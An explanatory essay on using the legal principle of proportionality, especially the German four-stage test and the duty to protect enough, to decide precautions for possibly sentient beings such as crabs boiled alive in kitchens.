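# Legal proportionality as a model for protecting possibly sentient beings

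## Sentience, precaution and proportionality

Proportionality is a principle of public law under which a state may restrict a person's rights only for a legitimate reason, and only as far as that reason justifies. Courts in Germany, the European Union and the European human-rights system use it to review laws and official decisions. Philosophers and policy-makers also use the word when discussing how far people should go to protect animals, unresponsive patients, fetuses and AI systems from suffering when it is unclear whether they suffer at all.

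Precaution and proportionality both bear on whether a state may require cooks to stun crabs before boiling them if nobody is certain that crabs feel pain.

### The crab, the cook and the state

If crabs can feel, the stakes for them are high. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch collects the measurements. Fregin and Bickmeyer recorded intense nervous activity in crustaceans dropped into boiling water. It began at immersion and lasted well over a minute, sometimes two and a half. Roth and Øines reached the same figure by heating crabs gradually, noting the internal temperature at which the animals stopped responding, and calculating how long a crab in boiling water would take to reach that temperature.

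Cooks who cannot boil crustaceans alive lose some freedom and some money. They can put a knife through the animal's nerve centres or buy an electrical stunner, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). Using the knife takes training, and even a skilled chef can need ten seconds. The burden is modest for one restaurant, but it adds up in a place like Wales, where shellfish make up 90% of the catch brought ashore (Neve, *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*).

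In Britain, several bodies help decide which animals the law treats as sentient. Parliament passed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which obliges ministers to consider how their decisions affect animal welfare. The first draft covered only vertebrates. Defra, the environment department, then asked a team led by Birch to assess the evidence on cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and true shrimps). The team reviewed more than three hundred studies and recommended protecting both groups, and the government amended its bill to include them.

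That Act places no duties on cooks, but the older regulations on killing animals might. Under them, nobody may "cause any avoidable pain, distress or suffering" to the animal. The Animal Law Foundation, a campaigning charity, argued in a letter to the Welsh Government that the Act and the regulations together already outlaw live boiling. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), the charity reasons that the law now recognises crabs as sentient and quicker ways of killing them exist, so the suffering that boiling causes is avoidable. Birch had looked at the same provisions two years earlier and thought the argument sound enough to make but too uncertain for a prosecution to be likely.

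The charity's letter could point to England, where ministers had already taken the same view but done little about it. In December 2025 Defra promised guidance that would call live boiling unacceptable. The strategy brought neither a ban nor a timetable, according to The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans*, so Chivers (2025) went too far in treating it as a coming ban in *England will ban boiling lobsters alive*. In its *crustacean welfare statement* (2026), the Shellfish Association of Great Britain accepted that the regulations seem to apply, but complained that the government had never explained what they mean in practice. There was still no firm date in November 2026, according to Plant Based News' *NYC Lawmakers Propose Ban On Boiling Lobsters Alive*. The Welsh Government has also called the practice unacceptable, and has asked an expert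 committee for an opinion on crustacean welfare.

Switzerland and New Zealand have gone further by forbidding live boiling without stunning. In New York City, two council members introduced a bill in November 2026 that would let restaurants keep serving lobster but ban them from boiling it alive. A first offence would bring a warning, and later ones a fine of up to $100, according to IBTimes UK's *NYC Lawmakers Move To Ban Restaurants From Throwing Live Lobsters and Crabs*.

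Animal advocates sometimes argue as if the factual question were settled. Edie Bowles, the founder of the Animal Law Foundation, told Neve that scientific consensus confirms crustacean sentience, and cited the London School of Economics review. Birch, who led that review, writes that his team neither achieved certainty nor claimed to. Opinion polls don't do much to settle the question either. Restaurant Online cites one in which almost 80% of the British public found it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if the animals experience pain, which is the point in dispute.

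### Sentience candidates

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being can be sentient without being clever or able to reflect on itself, and it might feel frustration or comfort without ever feeling pain. Reacting to a stimulus is not enough for sentience. Many animals have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damaging heat or pressure. These are a basic prerequisite for pain, but having them does not show that an animal feels it. In 2022 a group of researchers grew neurons in a dish, connected them to the video game Pong and called the result sentient because it adapted to electrical signals. Birch objects that any living cell would probably count as sentient by this standard.

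Whether crabs are sentient depends on what kind of brain sentience requires, and scientists disagree about that. Birch sorts the views with serious evidence behind them into five positions. The narrowest ties sentience to brain structures found only in primates. The widest ties it to the midbrain or to anything that serves the same function, which might include a region of the insect brain. Three positions exclude crabs because they limit sentience to primates, to mammals or to vertebrates, while the other two leave the possibility open.

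Birch doubts that research will settle this soon. He therefore proposes, most briefly in his *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), to stop asking whether a being is sentient and to ask whether it is a *sentience candidate*. A being qualifies if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

- The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience "that it would be irresponsible to ignore" in policy decisions affecting the being.
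- The evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare, and to design and assess precautions.

Birch admits that "irresponsible" is a value judgement, and he puts no number on "realistic possibility". On a probability scale widely used in the British government, that phrase means a chance of 40% or more, which he finds too demanding. But there has to be positive evidence of sentience, because at present nobody can conclusively rule it out for anything.

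The second condition excludes beings about which so little is known that any protective measure would be a guess. Birch classes some of these as *investigation priorities*, meaning that further research could plausibly make them candidates and that human activity affects them in ways that would then call for precautions. He counts crabs, lobsters and crayfish as candidates and penaeid shrimps, a commonly farmed group, as investigation priorities. Parliament's Sentience Act is more inclusive and covers all decapods.

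A *precaution* is a measure that people take to reduce a risk of harm before anyone has proved the harm or its cause. Stunning a crab is a precaution, and so is giving pain relief to a patient who shows no sign of awareness. Birch gives the example of Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after a brain inflammation. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and explained nothing to her. When she could communicate again, she described the pain and fright of having her airway suctioned. Birch argues that treating a sentient being as unfeeling tends to be a terrible mistake, while people who make the opposite mistake usually lose only time and money.

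He bases the case for precaution on this asymmetry and not on "the precautionary principle", a general rule for decisions under uncertainty that he doubts exists. Someone could reject precautionary thinking about chemicals or the climate and still accept it here. But a second asymmetry favours the cook, whose loss is certain while the crab's is only possible.

### Two duties

Birch looks for principles that people with very different moral and religious views could all accept. His Framework Principle 1 is a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if no reasonable moral outlook could defend the activity that causes it, such as torturing an animal for fun. It is also gratuitous if the activity is defensible, such as killing crabs for food, but the people doing it fail to take proportionate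 precautions.

The word "proportionate" replaces an older standard. In the 1990s the theologian Michael Banner, who chaired a British committee on animals in science, proposed that people should minimise even justified harm to animals as far as reasonably possible. Birch objects that it is always reasonably possible to stop the harmful activity altogether. People could give up farming animals, or driving, which kills many of them by accident, but there is no consensus that they must. He thinks people do agree that they should do *enough*, given the strength of their reasons and the severity of the suffering. This standard is vague and leaves an industry room to argue that a cruel practice is necessary, which is why animal-rights theorists have criticised principles of this kind. Birch concedes that the standard is thin but says that anything stronger would lose the consensus.

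Principle 1 applies to sentient beings, so by itself it gives no guidance about crabs, whose sentience is uncertain. Under Framework Principle 2, if a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that put it at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. The principle also requires that policy-makers eventually reach a decision. A cook who privately believes that crabs feel nothing is not exempt. On this view, the cook is negligent if they don't know the relevant evidence, and reckless if they know it but refuse to take proportionate precautions.

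This is a duty to *consider* precautions, and there may be none worth taking. Birch imagines scientists finding signs of sentience in dust mites. People might then conclude that nothing they could do for the mites would be proportionate.

The two principles differ in whether a breach depends on the animal actually being sentient. Suppose that crabs feel nothing, and that a cook boils one without considering whether it might suffer. The cook has caused no gratuitous suffering, but was still reckless or negligent by the wording of Principle 2, because the fault lies in ignoring a risk. So at least one of the duties can bind people, and they can breach it, even if no one ever learns whether the animal could suffer.

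### What courts mean by proportionality

When a person complains that a measure restricts a right, a court applying proportionality review asks whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the burden. The test applies to *qualified* rights, which a state may restrict proportionately; absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no restriction. For a rule requiring cooks to stun crabs, the aim would be to spare crabs pain, a milder measure might be a leaflet for cooks, and the burden would be the price of the stunner and the time it takes. The cook would be the complainant, and the crab's interests would be considered only as part of the state's aim.

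Because British regulations on killing animals refer to "avoidable" suffering, a cook who kills a crab must justify the suffering this causes. Proportionality review instead requires the state to justify the restrictions it imposes on the cook. Both involve a search for alternatives, but proportionality review looks for less restrictive ways to regulate the kitchen rather than less painful ways to kill the crab.

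Other parts of the law use "proportionality" differently. In criminal law, a proportionate sentence fits the gravity of an offence already committed. In the law of war, commanders may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They have to predict the harm, but nobody doubts that civilians can be hurt. In everyday speech, calling a reaction disproportionate usually just means it was excessive.

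Birch uses proportionality mainly to guard against doing too little, though one of his four tests for judging a precaution guards against doing too much. The tests resemble the questions courts ask, and he draws on the idea of qualified rights in human-rights law, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that he took the tests from there.

### Three uncertainties

The doubt about crabs is really three doubts, and they call for different evidence.

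One question is whether the being is sentient. For crabs, the answer depends on which theory of the brain is correct, and more experiments on crabs may not settle that.

It also matters how badly the being fares if it is sentient. Two and a half minutes of nervous activity gives some idea of how long the suffering might last, but little idea of how intense it is. A crab might be in agony throughout, or it might feel something dim that fades within seconds.

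The last question is whether the measure helps, and the evidence is less reassuring than campaigners tend to suggest. Fregin and Bickmeyer also tested a leading commercial stunner. It set off seizure-like activity in lobsters and crayfish, and the animals did not react to touch for ten to sixty minutes afterwards. When the researchers put stunned crayfish into boiling water, the nervous response was much weaker than in unstunned ones but did not vanish. Nobody knows what the seizure feels like, if it feels like anything, or whether an animal that has stopped moving has stopped feeling. RSPCA Australia, which publishes advice on how to kill crustaceans, warns that no definitive conclusions about the humaneness of the methods are possible yet. Freezing shows how easily people can misjudge a method. Chivers lists it among the more humane options, yet crabs in a home freezer take more than an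 hour to die and shed limbs as they do, which Birch reads as a sign of distress. Given these uncertainties, Birch recommends more than one precaution, with the animal stunned, then killed quickly by mechanical means, and only then boiled.

Courts routinely face doubt about whether a measure helps, because legislators act on forecasts and judges have to decide how much proof to demand of them. Courts are also used to arguments about how serious a harm is. They rarely have to ask whether those affected can suffer at all, because the people whose interests they weigh plainly can.

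The nearest exceptions are hospital cases in which a family contests the decision to switch off a brain-dead patient's life support. Judges in these cases can rely on the agreement that sentience does not survive the death of the brain, and the serious disputes are about whether doctors diagnosed brain death correctly. There is no such agreement about whether crabs are sentient.

Doubt about sentience also affects the other two questions. A government that lowers a speed limit can count the accidents afterwards. If it orders cooks to stun crabs, it can count the crabs that stop moving, but it can't directly observe whether they suffer less. A judge could still compare the price of two stunners, or ask whether a leaflet would change what chefs do, without any view about crabs' minds. Without such a view, it looks much harder to judge whether the crab's gain justifies the cook's loss. So anyone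 who wants to use the courts' test to protect possibly sentient beings first needs to know which parts of it depend on knowing that someone is harmed.

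## The four-stage test and how German courts built it

The proportionality test, which a cook could use to challenge a rule on stunning animals, began as a check on the Prussian police. German judges later applied it to parliaments as well, and it spread from Germany to most of Europe.

### From police orders to statutes

In the German states, the work of the "police" once included looking after the whole welfare of the population. Officials could chain a baker to the town pillory for making his rolls too small, as Durner recounts in *Kreuzbergerkenntnis*. A Prussian code of 1794 defined the task more narrowly, as keeping public peace, security and order and averting danger, but administrators went on reading "order" to mean welfare.

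The Prussian Higher Administrative Court rejected that reading in 1882. Three years earlier the Berlin police had issued an ordinance to protect a national monument on the Kreuzberg, a hill outside the city. It banned nearby buildings that spoiled the view of the monument or the view from its foot, with the police settling the details case by case. When they refused a landowner permission for a four-storey block of flats, he sued and won. The judges held that keeping order did not mean promoting the common good in general, noting that the drafters of the code had deliberately struck out the words "public prosperity". They accepted that a grossly ugly building might disturb public order, but not that a slightly worse view did. The state would have to pass a statute to protect views.

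In Kreuzberg, the judges asked whether the police had any power to impose the height limit. They did not ask whether the limit was excessive, so it is not a proportionality case, though lawyers usually celebrate it as the breakthrough to a police force bound by law. Durner places the same court's rulings on proportionality in the years that followed. According to Grimm's *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (2007), by the end of the century Prussian judges expected the police to have a lawful purpose, choose suitable means and use the least intrusive means available. In some cases they also asked whether the goal was important enough to justify the intrusion.

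None of this bound the legislature. Under the reasoning in Kreuzberg, the Berlin police could have imposed their height limit once a statute provided for it. The Basic Law, West Germany's 1949 constitution, changed that by placing fundamental rights above statutes and making them binding on lawmakers. Yet it lets the state limit some of these rights, including the right to life, simply "by law or pursuant to law". Such a clause stops officials from acting without a statute, but it hardly restrains lawmakers. Apart from a ban on singling people out, the main protection left in the text was that no limit may touch the "very essence" of a right. Grimm thinks the missing argument is easy to supply: a constitution that values individual freedom so highly cannot sensibly let lawmakers cut away everything except that core.

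The Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, never set out the argument in this way. It mentioned proportionality in 1954 as if it were beyond doubt, extended it to all fundamental freedoms in 1963, and only in 1965 said that it came from the rule of law and the nature of fundamental rights. Grimm, who later sat on the court, suspects that the early judges did not foresee how large a role the principle would play, and it was already settled law by the time they noticed.

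### The Pharmacy judgment

The court (BVerfG in its German abbreviation) gave its first detailed account of the principle in BVerfG's *Apotheken-decision* (1958), usually called the Pharmacy judgment. According to a Chinese translation of the ruling, BVerfG's *關於「職業自由（工作權）」之判決* (1958), the complainant had been a licensed pharmacist since 1940. He left the Soviet zone in 1955, found a job in a Bavarian pharmacy and applied to open his own in the town of Traunreut. The authorities refused. Bavarian law allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and if it would not weaken neighbouring pharmacies so much that they could no longer operate properly.

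The Basic Law guarantees the free choice of an occupation and allows statutes to regulate it. The judges concluded that the more a statute interferes with this choice, the stronger its justification must be. They refused to let lawmakers decide how much freedom there should be, because the right would then not protect anyone against the legislature, even though the constitution requires the legislature to respect it.

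They then graded the possible restrictions. A statute that only regulates how people do their work needs a sensible reason based on the common good and must not burden them excessively. Lawmakers may require training or other personal qualifications if these are not out of proportion to the goal of doing the job properly. Lawmakers may exclude fully qualified people because of conditions those people cannot influence only if this averts serious dangers to an extremely important public interest, and those dangers must be "provable or highly probable". Lawmakers must also start with the mildest kind of restriction and may move to a harsher kind only if they can show that the milder one would very probably not be enough.

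The Bavarian rule was of the harshest kind. The judges also suspected that such rules exist mainly to protect established businesses from competition, a purpose that could never justify them. They struck down both the rule and the refusal.

### The four questions

Since then the German court has asked much the same questions about every statute that limits a fundamental right. It asks them in order and stops at the first one the statute fails.

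**Legitimate aim.** The court first identifies the statute's purpose, usually from its legislative history, and then asks whether the constitution forbids that purpose. Lawmakers do not have to show that the purpose is important, because in a democracy they decide what deserves a law. Very few statutes fail this stage, though one that pursued racial discrimination would.

**Suitability.** The statute must be able to help achieve its aim. A slight contribution is enough, so few statutes fail at this stage too. In 1980 the court struck down a hunting law that made falconers pass a shooting test, even though they hunt with birds rather than guns. Lawmakers need not prove that a measure will work. When they have to rely on forecasts, as with a new type of nuclear reactor in the Kalkar case of 1978, the court allows them some room for error but expects them to watch developments and amend the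 law if necessary. How closely it checks a forecast depends on the field, the availability of reliable facts and how much is at stake. Its review ranges from checking only that the forecast is not obviously wrong to examining its substance in detail.

**Necessity.** The court asks whether a measure that restricts the right less would achieve the aim *equally well*. The person challenging the law usually proposes the alternative. A milder measure is normally easy to think of, as Grimm observes, but it is much harder to show that it would work equally well. If the alternative would achieve even slightly less, the statute passes this stage, however cheap the alternative is.

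The comparison doesn't work when the burden is money, because making someone else pay would always be milder for the person complaining and just as effective. So the court leaves these cases to the last stage. The state of Hesse, for example, required publishers to give its libraries a free copy of everything they published. A publisher of expensive art books with tiny print runs complained, and the court held that the state could insist on the copies but had to compensate publishers burdened this heavily.

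**Balancing.** At this last stage, the judges compare the harm to the right with the benefit to the protected interest. They consider how severely the law restricts the right, how serious and how likely the danger is, and how far the law would reduce it. They have no fixed ranking of rights to rely on. A law fails if it restricts the right too much for what it achieves. In 2007 the court considered a law that required people who trim horses' hooves to learn the full range of a farrier's techniques. The court could not rule out that the wider training did some good, so it did not find the law strictly unnecessary. But the benefit was marginal and did not justify the burden, so the law failed at this stage.

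Grimm defends balancing with an invented statute that lets police officers shoot someone dead if nothing else will stop him from destroying property. Protecting property is a legitimate aim. Shooting the man helps achieve it, and no milder measure would work, because the officers may shoot only as a last resort. A court that stopped at the necessity stage, without balancing, would have to uphold the statute.

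### The crab-stunning rule, stage by stage

Suppose a legislature requires restaurants to stun crabs before boiling them, and a cook complains that this restricts the freedom to practise an occupation. The cook can still work as a cook and serve crab, so under the Pharmacy judgment this is the mildest kind of restriction, and the legislature does not have to show that it is averting provable or highly probable dangers. Doubt about whether crabs are sentient still comes up at every stage of the test.

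Uncertainty about whether crabs suffer first matters when lawmakers word the aim. They could aim to prevent crabs from suffering or to reduce the *risk* that crabs suffer. A court would accept both aims, because the constitution forbids neither. But under the first, the government would have to defend a claim about crabs that it cannot prove, while under the second, a realistic possibility of suffering is enough. Lawmakers might instead aim to reassure diners who dislike the practice. Then it would not matter whether crabs feel anything, but the court would have much less to weigh in the rule's favour at the balancing stage.

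The doubt matters more at the suitability stage. If crabs feel nothing, making cooks stun them, like making falconers shoot, is a burden that cannot contribute to its aim. Nobody can show whether crabs feel anything, but a court that lets lawmakers act on defensible forecasts would probably let them act on a defensible reading of the evidence. The threshold is also low, so the weaker nervous response that Fregin and Bickmeyer measured in stunned crayfish would count as a contribution, provided that the response has something to do with suffering. The duty to keep watching, which the court imposed in Kalkar, would be harder to carry out because nobody can directly observe whether stunned crabs suffer less. Lawmakers would have to follow the research instead.

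At the necessity stage, the cook might propose a leaflet instead of the rule. A leaflet would cost almost nothing, but some cooks would ignore it, so it would be less effective and could not defeat the rule. If the rule requires an electrical stunner, the cook could argue more strongly that a quick cut through the nerve centres with a knife spares the crab just as much and costs less. A judge could decide this without knowing whether crabs are sentient, but would need to know which method is worse for them if they are, which is also uncertain. If experts cannot rank the two methods, the lawmakers' choice would probably stand, though a rule allowing either would be safer in court.

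The doubt causes the most difficulty at the balancing stage. Grimm warns judges to weigh only the part of each value that the law affects, not the whole value. The court would therefore weigh a few minutes of the cook's time and the price of a stunner, but not the freedom to choose an occupation. Against these it would weigh the pain the crab might feel before dying, but not the crab's life, since the crab dies either way. The court would then have to discount that pain for the chance that the crab feels nothing, and again for the chance that stunning does not help. Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, later included the reliability of the facts as a separate factor in a formula for this kind of weighing.

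The stunning rule would probably survive, because its burden is so light that even a modest chance of preventing severe pain could justify it. With a heavier burden, such as a total ban on selling crab, the outcome would depend on how likely crabs are to feel pain and how much they feel, which nobody knows.

### The test outside Germany

In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), a German exporter that had forfeited a deposit under European farming rules argued before the European Court of Justice that the scheme was disproportionate under the Basic Law. The court declined to measure European law against a national constitution, but it agreed to protect fundamental rights as principles of European law. It examined the scheme on that basis and upheld it.

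*Fedesa* (1990) shows how lenient the review can be. Manufacturers had challenged a European ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The Court of Justice repeated the usual requirements that a measure be appropriate and necessary, the least onerous one available, and not out of proportion to its aims. But it added that in agricultural policy, where lawmakers have wide discretion, it would annul a measure only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. Under that standard, a European stunning rule would be hard to overturn, and judges would have little reason to look closely at the evidence about crabs.

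The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to limit qualified rights if this is "necessary in a democratic society". The court does not go through fixed stages. It also leaves national authorities a margin of appreciation, which is some room to judge what their society needs. This margin is narrow for restrictions on political debate and wide for economic policy.

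In Canada, the Supreme Court adopted its own staged test in *R v Oakes* (1986) to interpret a clause that permits only "reasonable limits" on rights. It is unclear whether Chief Justice Dickson knew the German cases. Grimm thinks they could have served as a model, but some of the wording resembles a 1980 American decision on advertising. At first the Canadian test was stricter than the German one. The government had to show a "pressing and substantial" concern and support its case with "cogent and persuasive" evidence. The German court treats limits on rights as a normal part of legislation, because people's rights collide, while *Oakes* treated them as exceptions.

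British judges came to proportionality late and mostly by way of Canada. Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, a lecture by the president of the UK Supreme Court, says that they hesitated to use it before the Human Rights Act came into force in 2000. In the *Daly* case of 2001 they accepted questions about the aim, the connection between the measure and the aim, and the availability of something milder. They did not clearly accept balancing until *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* in 2013, a case about whether the government could exclude an Iranian bank from London's financial markets because of Iran's nuclear programme. There Reed set out the four questions that British courts now use:

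1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising" the objective?
4. Do the effects on people's rights outweigh the importance of the objective, as far as the measure will actually contribute to it?

Unlike the German version, the third question lets a British judge consider an alternative that achieves somewhat less, as long as the loss is acceptable. So a British court might consider the cook's leaflet, which a German court would dismiss, if the cook could show that nearly all restaurants would follow it. The last few words of the fourth question also matter to the cook, because they let the government count the importance of animal welfare only to the extent that stunning crabs would serve it.

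Reed also corrects some common misunderstandings, mostly in ways that favour the government. Lawmakers may adopt general rules even if these are hard on a few people. A chef who is unusually quick with a knife, for example, could not overturn a sensible stunning rule on that ground. Parliament assesses proportionality before judges do, and the more carefully it has done so, the more weight its view deserves. A government that had commissioned a scientific review, as Defra did for the Sentience Act, would be better placed than one that had reacted to a newspaper campaign.

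Reed's other correction is that proportionality is a question of law. Appeal courts can therefore decide it afresh, whereas they generally leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone. This distinction is awkward for the crab rule, because whether crabs feel pain looks like a question of fact, but what the state may do while the evidence is inconclusive is a question of law.

### Where the weighing takes place

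The German and Canadian tests are almost the same on paper, but Grimm found that the courts used them quite differently. In Canada, most laws that failed did so at minimal impairment, the Canadian name for necessity, and the judges had little left to say at the final stage, balancing. In Germany, the great majority failed at balancing. The German court had rarely overturned a statute this way in its first quarter-century, and began to do so regularly only in the late 1970s, once its own position was secure.

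Part of the explanation is technical. German judges ignore the importance of the aim until the last stage, balancing. Before then, they accept even a slight contribution to the aim and compare only equally effective alternatives, so few laws can fail before balancing. Canadian judges asked at the outset whether the aim was important enough, and considered the law's effects along the way. But Grimm also had the impression that Canadian judges avoided balancing because they feared it would look like making policy. If so, he thought, they were deceiving themselves. He found their long discussions of minimal impairment, for instance in *Keegstra* (1990), full of value judgements, more so than the German court's treatment of the same stage.

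Bernhard Schlink, a German law professor, shares this fear. He accepts that judges may balance when they review officials and lower courts, but argues that politicians should set priorities between conflicting interests in legislation. Grimm's answer is the shooting statute and his advice to weigh only what the law actually affects. He is defending the practice of his own former court, and his advice makes balancing more disciplined but doesn't settle how much weight a judge should give a particular loss. Still, Canadian judges have since moved closer to Grimm's view. In 2009 Chief Justice McLachlin wrote in the *Hutterian Brethren* case that courts take full account of how severely a law affects people only at the final question, and Reed relies on her when he calls that question essential.

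So anyone who adapts the test for crabs has to do more than copy the four questions. They must also decide, for example, whether an alternative has to work equally well. If it only has to work nearly as well, someone must decide how much extra risk to the crab is acceptable to save kitchens money. That is already a judgement about how much the crab's possible pain matters, though it may look like a technical comparison of methods.

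The other decision is whether to keep balancing, since that stage depends most on knowing whether crabs can suffer. The necessity stage cannot replace it. If lawmakers wanted to remove every risk of pain to crabs in kitchens, a complete ban on cooking them would pass the necessity stage, because no milder rule removes the risk entirely. A similar ban would pass just as easily for an animal with a one in a thousand chance of being sentient as for one that is almost certainly sentient.

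## The constitutional duty to protect enough

Proportionality review sets an upper limit on what the state may do. A cook who has to stun crabs can ask a court whether the state has gone too far, but if the state makes no rule, the cook has nothing to challenge and no court asks the four questions. Precaution for a vulnerable being also needs a lower limit, because the state is more likely to do nothing, or too little to help, than to do too much. Birch's adequacy test guards against inadequate protection, as does a rule in German constitutional law that judges developed for human beings.

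### The duty to protect

Fundamental rights began as limits on the state. The right to life, for example, forbids officials to kill people. In its *Judgment of 25 February 1975* on abortion, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must also actively protect life before birth. Later rulings apply the same duty to dangers from other people, pollution and climate change.

In a second abortion case, the Federal Constitutional Court (1993) set a minimum for how much protection the state must provide. It called this the prohibition of insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*), a term it took from legal scholarship. Lawmakers may choose the form of protection, but it must be appropriate and effective. How much protection the state owes depends on how important the protected interest is and how much it needs protection, weighed against competing interests, so even the duty to protect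 life does not override all other interests.

Lawmakers must also analyse the facts carefully and make defensible forecasts. In 1993 experts disagreed about whether compulsory counselling would protect unborn life better than the existing system of criminal penalties with exceptions. The judges let lawmakers try counselling despite this uncertainty, but told them to watch its effects and improve the law if necessary.

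The judges had no such doubt about whom the state must protect. They held that human life has dignity wherever it exists, and they did not make protection depend on the stage of pregnancy or on what a fetus can feel. That reasoning does not extend to crabs, which are not human and whose claim to protection depends largely on whether they can suffer.

Courts also review a failure to protect more cautiously than an interference. A right against interference forbids a particular act, and a judge can strike that act down. The state can usually fulfil a duty to protect in many different ways, and lawmakers have to choose among them. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), a ruling on climate policy, the judges called this an essential difference. They said they would find a breach only if the state:

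- has taken no precautions at all,
- has taken measures that are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or
- has fallen significantly short of the goal of protection.

The last possibility makes the rule stricter than a ban on useless laws. The judges had already warned in 1993 that a measure to protect human life can be insufficient even if it isn't completely inadequate.

### The corridor between too little and too much

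The two limits leave lawmakers a range of choices. In 1993 they could have kept the criminal penalties and narrowed the exceptions, or moved to counselling. The court would not let them treat abortion as generally lawful, which it considered too little protection. They also could not require a woman to continue a pregnancy whatever the sacrifice, because that would violate her rights.

Suppose that crabs had a comparable claim to protection and that someone could measure how much each rule benefits them and burdens cooks. The numbers below are invented.

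| Measure | Gain for crabs | Burden on cooks |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| A leaflet on humane killing | 2 | 1 |
| A duty to stun crabs or kill them quickly with a knife | 8 | 3 |
| The same duty, with cameras in every kitchen | 9 | 8 |
| A ban on cooking crab | 10 | 30 |

The ban goes too far because its burden far exceeds its gain. Having no rule protects crabs too little, and the leaflet probably does too, since most crabs would still be boiled alive. Lawmakers could choose the duty with or without the cameras. A court might think the cameras' benefit doesn't justify their burden and still have to accept them.

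### Whether the lower limit adds anything

German constitutional lawyers disagree about whether the prohibition of insufficient protection is a separate rule or only proportionality seen from the other side.

The argument for treating them as one rule is that the same two interests conflict either way. If lawmakers choose the leaflet over the duty to stun, cooks save 2 and crabs lose 6. A court could find that loss disproportionate without any new doctrine, by applying the usual balancing to what the state failed to do. The 1993 judgment gives this view some support, because under it the protection the state owes already depends on the competing interests.

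Some lawyers go further and argue that the two limits meet, leaving no corridor between them. If the state must take every step that is worth its burden and may take no others, only one row of the table is allowed. The duty to stun is worth adding to the leaflet, but the cameras are not worth adding to the duty because they add 1 to the benefit for crabs and 5 to the burden on cooks.

Lawyers who defend a separate rule reply that ordinary proportionality review accepts whatever level of protection lawmakers choose. Suppose lawmakers want only to inform cooks. A leaflet serves that aim, no milder measure serves it equally well, and its small benefit outweighs its small burden. It passes all four stages without any judge asking whether the aim was ambitious enough. Reviewing an omission also differs in practice from reviewing a statute, because the court has no text to examine and must first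 work out what the state should have done.

The first group seems right that both limits require the same weighing, so the lower limit doesn't give judges a new way to compare a crab's pain with a cook's money. But the limits meet only if the constitution demands the single best measure. The German court demands much less, stepping in only when protection falls *significantly* short, which leaves many imperfect laws standing. Even if this is only judicial restraint and the constitution itself has one correct solution, lawmakers would keep their choice in practice. And nobody knows enough about crabs to fill in the middle column of the table, so nobody could identify the one correct row.

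### Animals in the constitution

Crabs have no fundamental rights under the Basic Law, so the duty to protect that the court derived from the right to life does not cover them. Their protection comes from Article 20a, which parliament added in the constitutional reforms of 1994 and extended to animals in 2002. The article requires the state to protect animals and the environment that life depends on, partly for the sake of future generations. The state must do this mainly through legislation, but the article also binds the executive and the courts.

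Article 20a is a state objective, so it binds the state without giving anyone a right to sue. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in 2021 that parliament had considered an individual right to environmental protection and decided against it, which is why the article stands outside the Basic Law's list of fundamental rights. Two environmental associations tried to bring the climate case as "advocates of nature", and the judges dismissed their complaint as inadmissible, though they conceded that Article 20a would obviously have more effect if individuals could enforce it. An animal charity bringing a constitutional complaint on behalf of crabs would face the same obstacle.

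Article 20a still has legal force. A court can review whether lawmakers have respected it, although they have considerable freedom in deciding the details. The state may not restrict anyone's fundamental rights through a law that violates the article. Article 20a also gives the state a constitutional reason for restricting what people do to animals. If a cook challenged a stunning rule, the government could rely on the article at the balancing stage, but the court would still have to weigh animal protection against the cook's freedom.

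The cook can go to court to argue that a rule protects crabs too much, but somebody else will probably have to argue that it protects them too little. In the 1993 case, the state of Bavaria and 249 members of the federal parliament asked the court to review the abortion statutes without claiming that the statutes violated their own rights. Politicians could challenge a weak animal-protection statute in the same way. However, they need a statute to challenge, so this procedure is of little use if lawmakers have done nothing.

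### What the court required under uncertainty

In the climate case, people from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal complained that Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 was too weak. The Act required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. The judges found no breach of the duty to protect life and health, because the Act was neither manifestly unsuitable nor completely inadequate. They said a plan would have been manifestly unsuitable if it had not aimed for climate neutrality, and completely inadequate if it had let the climate change and relied only on adapting to it.

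They then turned to Article 20a and to how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, which scientists could estimate only roughly. An official advisory council had calculated a remaining budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards, for a 67% chance of keeping global warming to 1.75°C. The emissions allowed by the Act would use up a little over 6 gigatonnes of that by 2030. But the council had relied on very uncertain global estimates by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC put the world's remaining budget for 1.5°C at 420 gigatonnes from 2018, and uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could shift its estimates by 400 gigatonnes in either direction.

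The government argued that nobody could draw conclusions from numbers like these. The judges disagreed, because the true budget could as easily be smaller than the estimate as larger. They held that Article 20a imposes a special duty of care on lawmakers when science is uncertain about causal relationships that matter to the environment. Lawmakers must take account even of "mere indications pointing to the possibility of serious or irreversible impairments", if these are reliable enough. The IPCC's estimates met this standard because the panel had evaluated the research extensively, checked the quality of its work and stated the remaining doubts.

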